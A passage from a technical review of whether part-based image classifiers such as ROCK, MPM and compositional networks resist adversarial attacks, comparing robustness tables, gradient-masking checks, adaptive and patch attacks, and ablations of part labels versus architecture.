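| TRADES with both additions | ResNeXt-101 | 55.0% | 29.3% | 14.2% |
| TRADES with both additions | ROCK | 54.5% | 34.2% | 17.3% |
| TRADES with both additions | ROCK built on ResNeXt-101 | 55.6% | 36.5% | 20.4% |

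With plain PGD training, ROCK leads ResNet-50 by only 1.3 points at 8/255. The stronger training method widens this lead to 5.8 points, so it does not make the part labels redundant. With that method, ROCK also beats the larger ResNeXt-101 by 3.1 points. When ROCK is itself built on ResNeXt-101, it leads the ordinary ResNeXt-101 by 6.2 points, with almost the same clean accuracy.

With 125 classes, ROCK labelled too much of each picture as background when the group trained it with TRADES. They corrected for this by dividing the background's share at each pixel by the square root of the number of classes, which is about 11.

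The ROCK figures are also less certain than those for ordinary networks. ROCK's rules have no gradient, so AutoAttack had to use a substitute, and a better substitute might have lowered the scores. Even if the 17.3% figure is accurate, ROCK got about five out of six attacked pictures wrong.

### All 1,000 classes: MPM on ImageNet

PartImageNet++ made it possible to test part supervision on the full ImageNet. Li and colleagues trained MPM and an ordinary ResNet-50 in the same way, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, and tested both on 10,000 validation images, ten from each class. They didn't use RobustBench's 5,000 images because those include none from three of the classes.

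They measured adversarial accuracy in four settings. Two use the usual limit on the change to each pixel value, at 4/255 and 8/255. The other two limit the total change, which lets an attacker concentrate on a few pixels. The ℓ1 setting limits the sum of all changes to 75, enough to switch 25 pixels from black to white. The ℓ2 setting limits the Euclidean length of the change to 2, enough to switch four single colour values from 0 to 255. Neither model had been trained against ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks.

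| Model | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Average of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier ResNet-50, by average | 66.8% | 35.6% | 12.8% | 3.6% | 16.5% | 17.1% |
| The group's own ResNet-50 | 67.1% | 38.1% | 12.6% | 5.0% | 21.6% | 19.3% |
| MPM | 67.8% | 39.1% | 13.6% | 6.2% | 24.3% | 20.8% |

MPM scored slightly higher in every column. At 4/255 the gain is one point, or about 100 of the 10,000 pictures. Sampling error can shift a score near 38% by about a point either way, although some of that cancels out if both models were tested on the same pictures. The average over four attacks is firmer evidence, because MPM's gain is 1.5 points and Li and colleagues put the average's margin of error below half a point. The largest single gain, 2.7 points, is against the ℓ2 attack.

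The group's improved training recipe raised the average by 2.2 points over the best earlier ResNet-50, without any part labels. Part supervision added another 1.5 points, using labels that took 8,000 hours to draw. If Li and colleagues had compared MPM only with earlier models, the gain would have been 3.7 points, more than half of it from the training recipe.

The gain in clean accuracy also shrank, from about 11 points on the 11 groups of PartImageNet to 0.7 on ImageNet. The larger amount of data is a likely reason, since a network with 1.3 million training pictures may learn from class labels much of what part labels would otherwise teach it. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this. MPM has a different design, was trained with half the attack budget, and got more than nine tenths of its part labels from another network. Pascal-Part also doesn't fit the pattern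 neatly, because it is the smallest dataset but had the smallest clean gains in the PGD comparison.

### Against the best robust classifiers of 2025 and 2026

Li and colleagues describe MPM's result as the state of the art for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, to the best of their knowledge. ResNet-50 dates from 2016, however, and newer networks are far more robust without any part labels. Reznik and colleagues list AutoAttack results for 21 robust classifiers on one sample of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Here are five of them beside MPM:

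| Model | Parameters | Clean | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPM (ResNet-50) | 25.6 million | 67.8% | 39.1% |
| ViT-S, a small vision transformer | 22.8 million | 73.4% | 49.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T, a small modern convolutional network | 28.6 million | 73.4% | 50.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

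The two small networks are the fairest comparison because they are about as large as MPM. They score more than ten points higher under attack and almost six points higher on clean pictures. The test samples differ, and a score from 1,000 pictures can be off by about three points, but that isn't enough to explain a ten-point gap. A newer architecture and training recipe improved robustness far more than part labels did.

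Results on the RobustBench leaderboard are similar. In July 2026, Bunzel found that its 30 ImageNet models averaged 73.1% clean accuracy and 46.7% adversarial accuracy at 4/255, so MPM would be well below the middle. The top entry, a modified Swin-L, had 78.8% clean and 62.1% adversarial accuracy. Extra training images do not explain the difference, because 29 of the 30 models used none. The newest entry on the whole leaderboard dated from 2024.

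A model can also get close to that record by learning from captions. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained a version of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with text, on attacked pictures from a web-scale collection. The resulting model, ΔCLIP, classifies an ImageNet picture by finding the class name that fits it best, without having trained on ImageNet's labels. It reached 74.8% clean accuracy and 60.0% under attack at 4/255. The best earlier robust CLIP in their comparison, an ordinary CLIP given a short round of adversarial training on ImageNet, reached 42.5% under attack. Wang and colleagues used a much larger network and larger input pictures than MPM, so these results can't settle whether captions help more than part labels. They do show that scaling up could still improve robustness more than Sitawarin and colleagues expected when they proposed richer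 labels as an alternative to more data.

Part labels might still make a modern network more robust. MPM's main tests all used a ResNet-50, so they don't show what would happen with a ConvNeXt or a Swin. ROCK's results with ResNeXt-101 are mildly encouraging because the gain did not shrink as the network grew, but the dataset had only 20,509 images.

### Why these results cannot be ranked

At a budget of 8/255, Downsampled has 39.4% adversarial accuracy on PartImageNet and ROCK has 17.3%. These accuracies are not directly comparable, because Downsampled chooses among 11 groups and ROCK among 125 classes. An attack that changes the predicted class from one bird species to another counts as an error for ROCK but not for Downsampled.

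MPM shows how much this matters, because Li and colleagues ran it on both tests. They trained it on ImageNet with a budget of 8/255, then let it choose only among the classes in each test:

| Test | Model | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 groups | Downsampled | 85.6% | not reported | 39.4% |
| 11 groups | MPM | 91.4% | 72.3% | 43.7% |
| 125 classes | ROCK | 54.5% | 34.2% | 17.3% |
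| 125 classes | MPM | 70.0% | 42.3% | 18.9% |

MPM drops from 43.7% to 18.9% between the two tests. This 25-point drop is larger than the gap between Downsampled and ROCK, so the different class sets alone could explain that whole gap.

MPM beats both older models here, but this isn't a fair ranking either. MPM was trained on 1.3 million images, more than 60 times as many as in the whole dataset used for ROCK, and Li and colleagues warn that the results are "not directly comparable" because the training data differ. The test images probably differed too, since Li and colleagues normally test on ImageNet's validation set, while the older models were tested on images held back from PartImageNet. The comparison also lacks an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the same 1.3 million images, which would have shown how much of MPM's lead comes from the data alone.

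The extra data seem to have helped mostly on clean images. On the 125 classes, MPM leads ROCK by 15.5 points on clean images but by only 1.6 points under attack at 8/255.

Li and colleagues made a fair comparison on ImageNet, using the same pictures, classes and attack. They trained a two-stage model based on Sitawarin and colleagues' design alongside MPM, and most of the difference disappeared. At 4/255, the two-stage model had 38.7% adversarial accuracy, 0.4 points below MPM and 0.6 above the ordinary ResNet-50.

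## Whether the gains survive attacks designed for part models

All the adversarial accuracies given so far are upper limits, because a stronger attack could lower any of them. The risk of overestimating robustness is greater for part models than for ordinary networks, because part models add steps that standard attacks may handle badly, such as ROCK's rules about touching parts. Many earlier defences with unusual steps turned out to have little or no robustness.

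### Why earlier defences only looked robust

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven owed their apparent robustness to gradients that an attacker could not follow. Some contained a step with no useful gradient. Others added randomness, so that the gradient changed from one run to the next, or repeated a calculation so many times that the gradient vanished or exploded. Once Athalye and colleagues worked around these obstacles, accuracy fell to 5% or less for five of the seven. Adversarial training, one of the two defences without hidden gradients, was still 47% accurate under attack on CIFAR-10.

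Athalye and colleagues handle a missing gradient with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the complete model, including the step that lacks a useful gradient, to get its prediction. The attacker replaces that step with a smooth approximation only when calculating how to change the pixels. Rounding, for example, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, but the rounded number is close to the original, so the attacker can calculate as if the number had passed through unchanged. Keeping the real step when running the model is important, because the attack was many times weaker or failed completely when Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both places.

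An attack can also fail because it optimises the wrong quantity. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen defences, almost all of which had withstood adaptive attacks by their own designers. They broke every one, though no single strategy worked against all thirteen. The designers' attacks had often maximised a quantity that poorly predicted whether the class would change. In a part model, for instance, an attack that tries to mislabel as many pixels as possible can succeed and still leave the predicted class correct. Tramèr and colleagues recommend finding the one or two components on which a defence depends and attacking those as simply as possible.

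Some test results suggest that a model has hidden gradients. If a gradient-free attack does better than a gradient-based one, or a much larger budget barely helps the attacker, the gradient-based search is probably failing. Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs, and later researchers began to treat their absence as proof of robustness. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that a model can show none of the five signs and still have hidden gradients.

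### Part structure without adversarial training

Without adversarial training, classifying from parts gave Sitawarin and colleagues' models no protection at 8/255. AutoAttack cut the Downsampled model's accuracy from about 95% to zero, and the Bounding-Box model also fell to zero. Even ordinary PGD reduced both to zero.

The group then aimed PGD at the segmenter instead of the class decision, to see whether the part map itself was hard to corrupt:

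| Model | Adversarial training | Pixels with the correct part label | Pictures with the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downsampled | No | 9.6% | 34.9% |
| Downsampled | Yes | 62.6% | 60.9% |
| Bounding-Box | No | 7.8% | 30.5% |
| Bounding-Box | Yes | 65.5% | 64.4% |

Without adversarial training, the attack corrupted more than 90% of the part map, so a part map is hard to corrupt only if the model has been trained to resist attacks.

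The last column also shows why damaging the map is the wrong goal for an attacker. The attack on the ordinarily trained Downsampled model left fewer than one pixel in ten correctly labeled, but the model still classified about a third of the pictures correctly. This is probably because the wrong labels were split among several animals, so none of them had a clear lead. An attack aimed directly at the class makes the model misclassify every picture without needing to damage the map this badly.

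### Checks on the adversarially trained models

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who co-wrote the 2018 study of hidden gradients, also worked on Sitawarin and colleagues' paper. Sitawarin's team avoided random and non-differentiable steps in their models, the obvious causes of hidden gradients, and then ran four further checks.

The first was to raise the attack budget. If the gradients were useless, accuracy might level off as the budget grew. Instead, AutoAttack's results fell almost to zero:

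| Budget | PartImageNet, Downsampled | PartImageNet, Bounding-Box | Cityscapes, Downsampled | Cityscapes, Bounding-Box | Pascal-Part, Downsampled | Pascal-Part, Bounding-Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 39.4% | 39.2% | 70.2% | 69.9% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| 16/255 | 13.6% | 12.6% | 24.3% | 16.6% | 24.8% | 20.1% |
| 24/255 | 3.5% | 3.9% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 4.3% |
| 32/255 | 1.1% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

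This rules out a search that gets stuck however large the perturbation budget is, but the attack could still miss some adversarial examples at 8/255, where they are harder to find.

The second check used RayS, an attack that uses only the model's predicted class, not its gradients or scores. After 10,000 steps, the Downsampled model still classified 71.0% of the PartImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 45.4% under PGD and 39.4% under AutoAttack. If the model's robustness had come from misleading gradients, RayS should have had an advantage. Its weaker result is only moderate evidence against that explanation, though, because an attack that leaves accuracy this high is not a demanding test.

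For the third check, the group had PGD increase both the class error and the part-labelling error, in case an attack on the class alone missed weaknesses in the segmenter, on which the classification depends. The mixed attack was weaker than the class-only attack, and more so as the weight on the part labels grew. The Downsampled model's accuracy was 45.4% under the class-only attack, 50.4% when both errors had equal weight and 57.5% when the part labels had nine tenths of the weight. A mixed attack can mislabel pixels that do not affect the decision, which does not help it change the predicted class.

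The fourth check split the two goals into separate stages. The attacker first corrupts the part map, then starts from the corrupted picture and tries only to change the class. This might help if ordinary PGD tends to start where it cannot reach a wrong class. The group tried four versions of the first stage. One maximised the segmenter's error, and the others pushed the map towards that of a picture from another class, chosen in different ways. For every version, they made five attempts with different random seeds and kept the best.

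Pushing the map towards a randomly chosen picture from a wrong class worked best on PartImageNet. It lowered Bounding-Box's accuracy from 45.7% under PGD to 43.3%, and Downsampled's from 45.4% to 44.0%. On Cityscapes, all four versions did worse than PGD. None of the four beat AutoAttack on any dataset, so a poor starting point does not seem to explain the models' robustness. But the group scored each attack separately. An attacker who ran all of them on every picture and counted any success would do at least as well as AutoAttack, and perhaps slightly better.

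Together, these checks make a large hidden weakness in the adversarially trained models unlikely. MPM is also unlikely to have one, because it runs as an ordinary ResNet-50 and AutoAttack can use its exact gradients without special treatment.

### ROCK's five adaptive attacks

ROCK is harder to test because its on-off rules have no gradient. Li and colleagues therefore designed five attacks that use only ROCK's differentiable operations. Each attack ran for 40 PGD steps.

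Four of the attacks target the segmenter by adapting DAG, an earlier attack on segmentation networks. At each step, they sum the gradients that raise each pixel's score for a chosen wrong label and lower its score for the right one, then move the image in that direction. The original DAG works only on pixels that the segmenter still labels correctly, but Li and colleagues found it more effective to attack all pixels at every step. The fifth attack, "importance", targets ROCK's final score but leaves out the check on whether parts touch.

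The table shows ROCK's accuracy under each attack, without adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 100% on faces and bodies, 80.7% on Pascal-Part and 66.7% on PartImageNet.

| Attack | Goal | Faces and bodies, 2/255 | Pascal-Part, 1/255 | PartImageNet, 0.5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Remove the correct part labels | 51.8% | 35.5% | 40.0% |
| Targeted | Copy the part map of another picture | 45.2% | 36.5% | 40.5% |
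| Background | Turn the whole object into background | 68.7% | 33.1% | 36.7% |
| Random | Break the map into random labels | 50.1% | 29.0% | 35.8% |
| Importance | Attack the final score without the touching rule | 73.0% | 28.2% | 31.3% |

These budgets are tiny. At 0.5/255, an attacker cannot change a pixel by even one brightness level, so an ordinary 8-bit file could not store the altered picture exactly. Doubling the budget to 1/255 reduced ROCK's accuracy to 10.7% on PartImageNet. In a later experiment on 50 of the PartImageNet classes, a budget of 2/255 reduced it to 3.9%. Part structure without adversarial training therefore slightly raises the budget at which accuracy collapses, but accuracy is already very low well below 8/255.

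Within that narrow range, ROCK did better than ordinary networks. Li and colleagues ran AutoAttack on it using the gradient from whichever of the five attacks had worked best. On PartImageNet at 0.5/255, ROCK's accuracy was 28.7%, compared with 19.3% for both ResNet-50 and the larger ResNeXt-101. On Pascal-Part at 1/255, its accuracy was 23.3%, compared with less than 3% for the other two.

A better attack might narrow the gap. Li and colleagues reported the lowest of the five accuracies for each dataset, but an attacker could choose the best attack for each picture. Switching from the five attacks to AutoAttack also lowered ROCK's accuracy on PartImageNet by 2.6 points and ResNet-50's by only 0.9, which hints that the five attacks were further from the best possible on ROCK than on ResNet-50.

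The importance attack also resembles the weaker method that Athalye and colleagues warn about, because it drops the touching rule altogether. BPDA would keep the real rule when running the model and use a smooth substitute only for the gradient. The substitute could be a measure that rises gradually as the gap between two parts closes. A BPDA attack could also target the class with the second-highest score, often a similar species, instead of copying the part map of an unrelated picture.

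Adversarial training doesn't remove this uncertainty. Li and colleagues trained ROCK on pictures from the random attack, then tested it with the same five attacks and AutoAttack. Tramèr and colleagues found that several defences, when combined with adversarial training, were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak. ROCK was more robust than ordinary networks in most of Li and colleagues' comparisons, but the attacks used to measure this all have the same limitation.

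### What the black-box tests settle

Xiao Li and Xiaolin Hu, who both worked on ROCK, later raised the main objection to it. In the 2026 paper on PartImageNet++, Li and colleagues write that ROCK's non-differentiable step "could lead to a potential overestimation of adversarial robustness".

The original ROCK paper contains a partial answer, from attacks that do not need the model's gradients. The simplest are transfer attacks, in which the researchers attacked an ordinary network at 8/255 and tested whether the same pictures fooled ROCK. With pictures made to fool ResNeXt-101, ROCK kept 31.8% accuracy on PartImageNet and ResNet-50 kept 12.4%. When the pictures came from a classifier with almost the same network as ROCK's own segmenter, ROCK's accuracy fell to 21.5%, compared with 13.4% for ResNet-50 and 17.0% for ResNeXt-101. Some of ROCK's advantage therefore came from being unlike the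 network under attack.

The group also ran three attacks that query the model directly. SPSA and NES estimate a gradient by adding small random changes to the picture and watching how the scores respond, with 5,120 queries per picture. RayS again uses only the predicted class. On PartImageNet at 4/255, without adversarial training, the accuracies were:

| Model | SPSA | NES | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|
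| ResNet-50 | 17.4% | 17.4% | 9.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 19.3% | 18.5% | 5.3% |
| ROCK | 35.9% | 37.1% | 16.1% |

ROCK's lead over ResNet-50 is 18.5 points under SPSA but 7.1 under RayS. SPSA and NES probably handle the rules as poorly as gradient attacks do. Their random changes are about a quarter of one brightness level, which will rarely create or remove a link between two parts, so the estimated gradient reflects little except the smooth part of the score. RayS does not use the score, so its result is a better test of the objection. It suggests that ROCK has a real advantage, but a smaller one than SPSA and NES indicate.

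RayS cannot show how low ROCK's accuracy would go under the best attack. ROCK classified 16.1% of pictures correctly under RayS at a perturbation limit of 4/255, but only 9.2% under AutoAttack with the substitute gradient at 1/255.

Li and colleagues also tested a version of ROCK without rules, which adds up the shares of each class's parts and so has usable gradients throughout. Under PGD at 0.5/255 on PartImageNet, its accuracy was 27.9%, compared with 31.3% for the full ROCK and 20.2% for ResNet-50. About two thirds of ROCK's lead remained without rules that could hide gradients. On Pascal-Part at 2/255, however, accuracy was 8.6% with the rules and 1.7% without them. Most of the remaining accuracy there depends on the rules, so hidden gradients could account for it.

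Nobody outside the group appears to have published a re-test of ROCK. The 2024 survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* cites ROCK as evidence that part-based reasoning withstands adaptive attacks, but relies on the original results. The 2026 comparison between MPM and ROCK also reuses ROCK's published accuracies.

This silence is common and is weak evidence for or against ROCK's robustness. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers do not usually consider breaking a single defence worth publishing. Old code is another obstacle. The group selected 211 papers on varied defences with public code, but could run the code from only 46 after a few hours' work on each. Their benchmark tests whether AI agents can break such defences unaided, and in March 2025 the best agent broke 21% of them. AI models have become much more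 capable since then, so an automated re-test of ROCK may now be practical.

### UnMask and the attacker who knows about it

UnMask, a 2020 system, detects attacks by comparing the parts it finds in an image with those expected for the predicted class. Freitas and colleagues report that it detected up to 96.75% of attacks, with false alarms on 9.66% of ordinary images. When it also replaced the predictions it flagged, its accuracy under attack averaged 31 percentage points higher than that of adversarial training.

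The simulated attackers knew the classifier but not UnMask's part check, so the comparison tests adversarial training against an informed attacker and UnMask against an uninformed one.

An informed attacker would try to fool both networks at once. UnMask's part detector is a Mask R-CNN, and the description of its training doesn't mention attacked pictures. Judging by the segmenters that lost more than nine tenths of their pixel accuracy, it would probably fail under attack. Tramèr and colleagues used a suitable method against several systems for detecting attacks. The attacker picks an ordinary picture of another class, such as a bird, and changes the bicycle picture until its internal features match the bird's. If this worked on both of UnMask's networks, the classifier would classify the picture as a bird and the detector would detect a beak and wings.

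Other detection systems have failed in this way. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites an early study in which Carlini and Wagner used adaptive attacks to evade all ten proposed detectors they tested. The paper describes adversarial training as still robust in practice, though resource-intensive and weak against kinds of attack not used in training.

The false alarms would be a problem even against an uninformed attacker. Half the pictures in Freitas and colleagues' detection test had been attacked. If only 10 pictures in 1,000 were attacked, the detector would raise about 10 correct alarms and 96 false ones at its reported rates.

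### Compositional networks and visible patches

All the attacks so far make small changes across the whole picture. An attacker can instead paste a visible patch over part of it, like a sticker on a road sign. Part structure might help more against a patch, because most of the object remains untouched.

Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues tested this in *Robustness Out of the Box* (2020) with compositional networks (CompNets), which are related to part models but need no part labels. A CompNet groups the features of an ordinary network into clusters that behave like part detectors, and learns which clusters tend to appear at each position for each class. A second model describes clutter. At every position, the CompNet uses whichever of the two fits better, so it can treat a strange region as something in front of the object and ignore it.

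A small example shows why this limits the damage. Suppose a picture of a car has three regions, which fit the class "car" with probabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.001, because a patch covers the third. They fit "bus" with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. Multiplying gives 0.00056 for car and 0.036 for bus, so the picture is classified as a bus. If the clutter model gives every region a probability of 0.1, no patch can push a region's contribution below 0.1. The third region then counts as clutter under "car", the total for car rises to 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.056, and the picture is classified correctly.

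The group used two attacks that can query the model but cannot see its parameters. *PatchAttack* (2020), which three of the group had helped to develop, trains a small agent to choose where to place a patch and which piece to cut from a collection of textures. Sparse-RS searches at random for the patch's position and pixel values. Patches covered at most 10% of the picture. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on pictures of everyday objects that the model had classified correctly:

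| Measure | VGG16, an ordinary network | VGG16 trained on patched pictures | CompNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 98.8% | 96.0% | 98.2% |
| Success of PatchAttack with 1 patch | 91.6% | 34.2% | 7.8% |
| Success of PatchAttack with 4 patches | 95.4% | 79.5% | 24.9% |
| Success of Sparse-RS with 1 patch | 99.6% | 75.4% | 18.0% |

This is the clearest case in which structure alone, without adversarial training, protected a classifier. People can also inspect the defence, because the CompNet can show which regions it ignored. In one picture, the attack pasted in images of wheels, and the CompNet marked them as clutter. The protection was weaker against larger attacks, which succeeded 49.2% of the time with eight patches and 71.8% of the time when one patch could cover half the picture.

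Similar classes were again a problem. On German traffic signs, where speed limits differ only in their digits, the CompNet's clean accuracy was 61.7%, against 95.2% for VGG16. Cosgrove and colleagues raised it to 93.0% by making the clusters more specific to each class and using an ordinary network's prediction whenever its confidence was at least 95%. These changes also raised PatchAttack's success rate from 23.7% to 64.4%, not far below the 79.9% for the network trained on patched pictures. The confidence rule may be part of the reason, since the CompNet isn't used when a patch makes the ordinary network confidently wrong.

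The CompNet experiments did not include an attacker with access to the model's parameters. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) found in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* that simple attacks with such access easily broke most existing patch defences. This finding doesn't directly apply to CompNets, because those defences clean up the picture before classifying it and a CompNet does not. The CompNet experiments also did not test small changes to every pixel. The clutter model has no obvious advantage against such changes, because they leave no clean regions for the CompNet to rely on.

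## Whether the gain comes from the part labels or from the architecture

Part models learn from part labels, which ordinary networks don't have, and many also have a different structure, with a segmenter followed by a second stage. If the robustness gain comes from the structure, designers should make models decide from parts alone. If it comes from the labels, an ordinary network could use them in training and drop them afterwards. Researchers can separate the two effects with an ablation, which removes one component of a model and keeps the rest the same.

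### Removing the labels

Sitawarin and colleagues trained their part models on the 11 groups of PartImageNet with the part loss switched off. The segmenter still produced a stack of maps and the small classifier still decided from them, but nothing tied any map to heads or torsos. All the models had PGD adversarial training, and the attack was AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Model | Part labels | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
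|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 74.7% | 37.7% |
| Downsampled | No | 76.9% | 39.6% |
| Downsampled | Yes | 85.6% | 39.4% |
| Bounding-Box | No | 78.1% | 39.9% |
| Bounding-Box | Yes | 86.5% | 39.2% |

The part labels raised clean accuracy by more than eight points in both models, but adversarial accuracy fell by 0.2 points in one and 0.7 in the other. The architecture alone added two to three points of clean accuracy and about two points of adversarial accuracy.

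Sitawarin and colleagues' conclusion that "most of the gain comes from the additional information" in the part labels holds for clean accuracy but not for adversarial accuracy. The labels account for 80% of the Downsampled model's gain in clean accuracy and 71% of the Bounding-Box model's, but the whole gain in adversarial accuracy appeared in models trained without them. The adversarial gain is itself uncertain, because it is much smaller than the difference that the learning rate and weight decay made to ResNet-50.

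The gain in clean accuracy may also be slightly overstated, because the group tried nine weights for the part loss in the labelled model and reported a favourable one, but did not retune the unlabelled model. With equal weight on parts and classes, the labelled Downsampled model had 83.9% clean and 39.9% adversarial accuracy, so the labels added seven points of clean accuracy instead of 8.7.

A gain in clean accuracy could arguably count towards robustness, since training can trade one for the other. With TRADES, the labelled Downsampled model was about ten points more robust than a ResNet-50 with the same clean accuracy of about 85%. But the group did not report TRADES results for the unlabelled part models, so it is unclear how much of those ten points came from the labels.

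A better backbone, the main network inside a model, can raise clean accuracy too. EfficientNet-B4, which is similar in size to ResNet-50, reached 83.1% clean and 37.1% adversarial accuracy without part labels. Its clean accuracy was 8.4 points higher than ResNet-50's, a gain almost as large as the one the labels gave the Downsampled model. The two improvements partly add up, as a part model built on EfficientNet-B4 reached 88.4% clean and 41.4% adversarial accuracy. With ResNeXt-50 as the backbone, the part model raised clean accuracy from 77.4% to 86.4% and adversarial accuracy from 36.9% to 39.6%. These tests show that the gain is not limited to ResNet-50, but they changed the labels and the architecture together, so they can't separate the effects of the two.

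The part labels are needed to make the maps interpretable, whether or not they cause the gain in robustness, because without labels a person has no reason to think that any of the maps shows a head.

### Removing the bottleneck

The opposite experiment keeps the part labels but lets the classifier bypass the part map. The Two-Headed variant does this by choosing the class from the segmenter's internal features. Sitawarin and colleagues trained it with five settings of the part-loss weight. The best version had 85.7% clean and 39.4% adversarial accuracy, almost the same as the Downsampled model. Forcing the decision through the part map therefore gave no extra robustness on this test, but it didn't reduce accuracy either, so people who want a readable part map can have one without losing accuracy.

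The variant whose classifier receives the photograph as well as the part map did worse. Its best clean accuracy was 82.6%, with 38.7% under attack. When the part loss had nine tenths of the weight, clean accuracy dropped to 72.7%, while adversarial accuracy was 39.5%. The Two-Headed result suggests that extra information is not harmful in itself. The difference may be that Two-Headed passes on features from a deep network, while the other variant gives raw pixels to a tiny classifier. That classifier has to learn how much to rely on the pixels from the class loss, which provides little training signal when its weight is only one tenth.

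On ImageNet, Li and colleagues compared MPM with a two-stage model of Sitawarin and colleagues' type. They also trained reduced versions of MPM, which had the same part labels but fewer side branches or no top-down connections. The parameter counts are for the finished models:

| Model | Parameters | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 without part labels | 25.6 million | 67.1% | 38.1% | 12.6% |
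| Two-stage model | 60.9 million | 67.3% | 38.7% | 13.0% |
| MPM | 25.6 million | 67.8% | 39.1% | 13.6% |
| MPM, last block only | 25.6 million | 67.3% | 36.9% | 8.8% |
| MPM, last two blocks | 25.6 million | 67.6% | 37.1% | 11.7% |
| MPM without top-down connections | 25.6 million | 67.4% | 36.9% | 11.7% |

At 4/255, MPM leads the two-stage model by 0.4 points, or about 40 of the 10,000 test images, which is too few to show that MPM is more robust. The result does show that a network can match the two-stage model with less than half the parameters and no part map, so the bottleneck does not produce the gain.

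The three reduced versions were each slightly more accurate than the unlabelled ResNet-50 on clean pictures but less accurate under attack. Part labels can therefore lower robustness if the network receives them in the wrong way. Li and colleagues also apparently compared these designs on the same pictures they used for the main result, so some of MPM's one-point lead over ResNet-50 could come from picking the best of four.

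A second experiment makes it less likely that the lead is due to chance. On 200 ImageNet classes, with a ResNeXt-50 backbone, part supervision again raised accuracy by about one point. Clean accuracy rose from 67.9% to 69.0%, and adversarial accuracy rose from 48.0% to 48.9% at 4/255 and from 27.6% to 28.5% at 8/255.

### Cheaper labels

If part outlines raise accuracy, the next question is how much of their detail the network needs. Sitawarin and colleagues trained part models on PartImageNet with several simpler kinds of label. All the part models below are Downsampled, except the one trained on part centres, which is Bounding-Box:

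| Labels besides the class | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9% | 39.6% |
| Part outlines for 10% of the pictures | 78.7% | 38.9% |
| Part centres | 82.6% | 39.7% |
| Whole-object outlines | 83.5% | 39.2% |
| Boxes around the parts | 84.1% | 39.7% |
| Part outlines for 10%, pseudo-labels for the rest | 84.9% | 39.8% |
| Part outlines for all pictures | 85.6% | 39.4% |

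Clean accuracy varies by almost nine points but adversarial accuracy varies by less than one point, so on this test the kind of label made almost no difference to robustness under PGD training.

Whole-object outlines separate the object from the background but contain no information about its parts. They still added 6.6 points of clean accuracy, compared with 8.7 for full part outlines, which leaves about two points for the parts themselves. On ImageNet, whole-object outlines helped MPM less consistently, raising its accuracy under two kinds of attack but slightly lowering it under the usual attack at 4/255.

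To make the box labels, the group drew the smallest rectangle around each part and trained the segmenter to fill that rectangle instead of the exact outline. A centre label is just a pair of coordinates. For each part, the centre loss is the squared distance between the predicted and the true centre:

(c₁ − c₁*)² + (c₂ − c₂*)²

Here c₁ and c₂ are the predicted coordinates, and the asterisks mark the true ones. If a head's true centre is at (0.2, −0.5) and the model places it at (0.3, −0.3), the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The training loss averages this error over all parts and adds a term that rewards high scores on the maps of the correct class. The group calculated both boxes and centres from the hand-drawn outlines, so the experiment measures the models' accuracy with these labels but not the time annotators would save.

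The simpler labels also did about as well as outlines on Cityscapes, but they did worse on Pascal-Part. Clean accuracy there was 77.3% with outlines, 66.2% with boxes and 62.9% with centres, while adversarial accuracy was 34.5% with outlines and 33.5% with either of the others. The ResNet-50 baseline in this comparison had 54.0% clean and 29.1% adversarial accuracy, which differs greatly from the baseline in the group's main results, so the figures for boxes and centres can be compared only with each other and with the outline figures given here. Precise outlines may matter more on Pascal-Part because it has so few training images.

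The group trained a segmentation network on about 2,000 hand-labelled pictures, a tenth of the training set, and used it to generate pseudo-labels for the remaining 18,000. With these labels, the part model came within 0.7 points of the clean accuracy it had with hand-drawn labels for every picture. Labelling 2,000 pictures by hand would take less than 200 hours at the PartImageNet++ rate of about five minutes per picture.

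Without the pseudo-labels, the same 2,000 images raised clean accuracy by only 1.8 points. MPM also did badly on ImageNet with only hand-drawn labels. In both studies, part labels helped much more when they covered nearly all the training images, even if a network had generated most of the labels.

Sitawarin and colleagues also doubled the training set to 40,000 pictures by adding ImageNet photographs that had class labels but no part labels. This raised ResNet-50's adversarial accuracy by 4.2 points to 41.9%, with clean accuracy rising to 77.7%. The part model, still with only 2,000 hand-labelled pictures, reached 87.1% clean and 44.5% adversarial accuracy. Part labels had left the Downsampled model's adversarial accuracy unchanged, so for someone who mainly wants robustness, adding photographs with only class labels may be more useful than adding part labels.

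### Parts, rules and weights in ROCK

ROCK can be taken apart in more steps, because its second stage is a set of hand-written rules and not a trained network. Li and colleagues tested versions without the weights on the rules, without the rules, and with whole-object labels in place of part labels. The table adds an ordinary classifier with almost the same backbone. None of these models had adversarial training, and the attack was PGD with 40 steps:

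| Version | Pascal-Part, clean | Pascal-Part, 1/255 | PartImageNet, clean | PartImageNet, 0.5/255 |
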